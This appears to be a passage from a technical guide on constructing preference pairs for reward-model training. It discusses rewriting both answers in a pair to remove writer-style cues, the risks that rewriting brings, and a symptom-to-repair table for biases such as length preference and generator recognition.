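Having one model rewrite both answers can reduce the stylistic differences that come from their having different writers. This helps most when quality lies in facts or results that someone can check after the rewrite, and when the builder can't balance how often each generator wins. The rewriter must treat both answers the same way, without knowing which one won. Paraphrases keep many traces of the original writer, so the builder should rerun the style-only classifier to see whether the rewriting helped.

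A capable rewriter may also correct mistakes. If it changes "1 hour 35 minutes" to "1 hour 25 minutes" in the train answer, both answers are right and the label is meaningless. It can also introduce an error into the chosen answer. Every rewritten pair therefore needs a new judgment, so the method takes more work than it first appears to.

Rewriting is unsuitable for answers whose form is part of their quality, such as poems, code or replies to a request for exactly three bullet points. Rewriting all the other answers leaves them in one style, so the reward model isn't trained to compare answers in different styles. Mixing rewritten pairs with unrewritten ones avoids this.

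### From symptom to repair

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Most sets are all good | The generators are too strong for the prompts | Add answers from weaker models, or drop prompts that these also answer well |
| Most sets are all bad | The generators can't solve the prompts | Write better answers from references |
| Candidates agree with each other but not with the reference | The reference may be wrong | Solve the problem again before writing anything |
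| Scores within a set differ by less than the judge's noise | The answers are nearly equal or the judge is unreliable | Average several judgments, or drop the pair |
| The chosen answer is usually longer | The judge or the stronger generators favor length | Match length differences in both directions |
| Style predicts the label in one domain only | That domain has too few writers | Divide the writing within the domain |
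| Style predicts the label only in guided pairs with different writers | One model wrote most of the guided answers | Let several models write them, half against their own weak answers |
| Style predicts the label even when one model wrote both answers | The instructions or the reference left traces, or style goes with quality | Read the pairs, then match length and format |
| Names predict the label but style features don't | Some generators usually win | Balance wins within each domain |
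| The reward model does worse on an unfamiliar family | It recognizes writers | Add families and balance their wins |
| The reward model likes a feature more than people do | The labels favor that feature | Add pairs in which it loses, or edit the last layer |
| DPO makes the model avoid its own correct answers | Many rejected answers are correct and differ only in style | Drop those pairs, or reverse them with a balancing weight |
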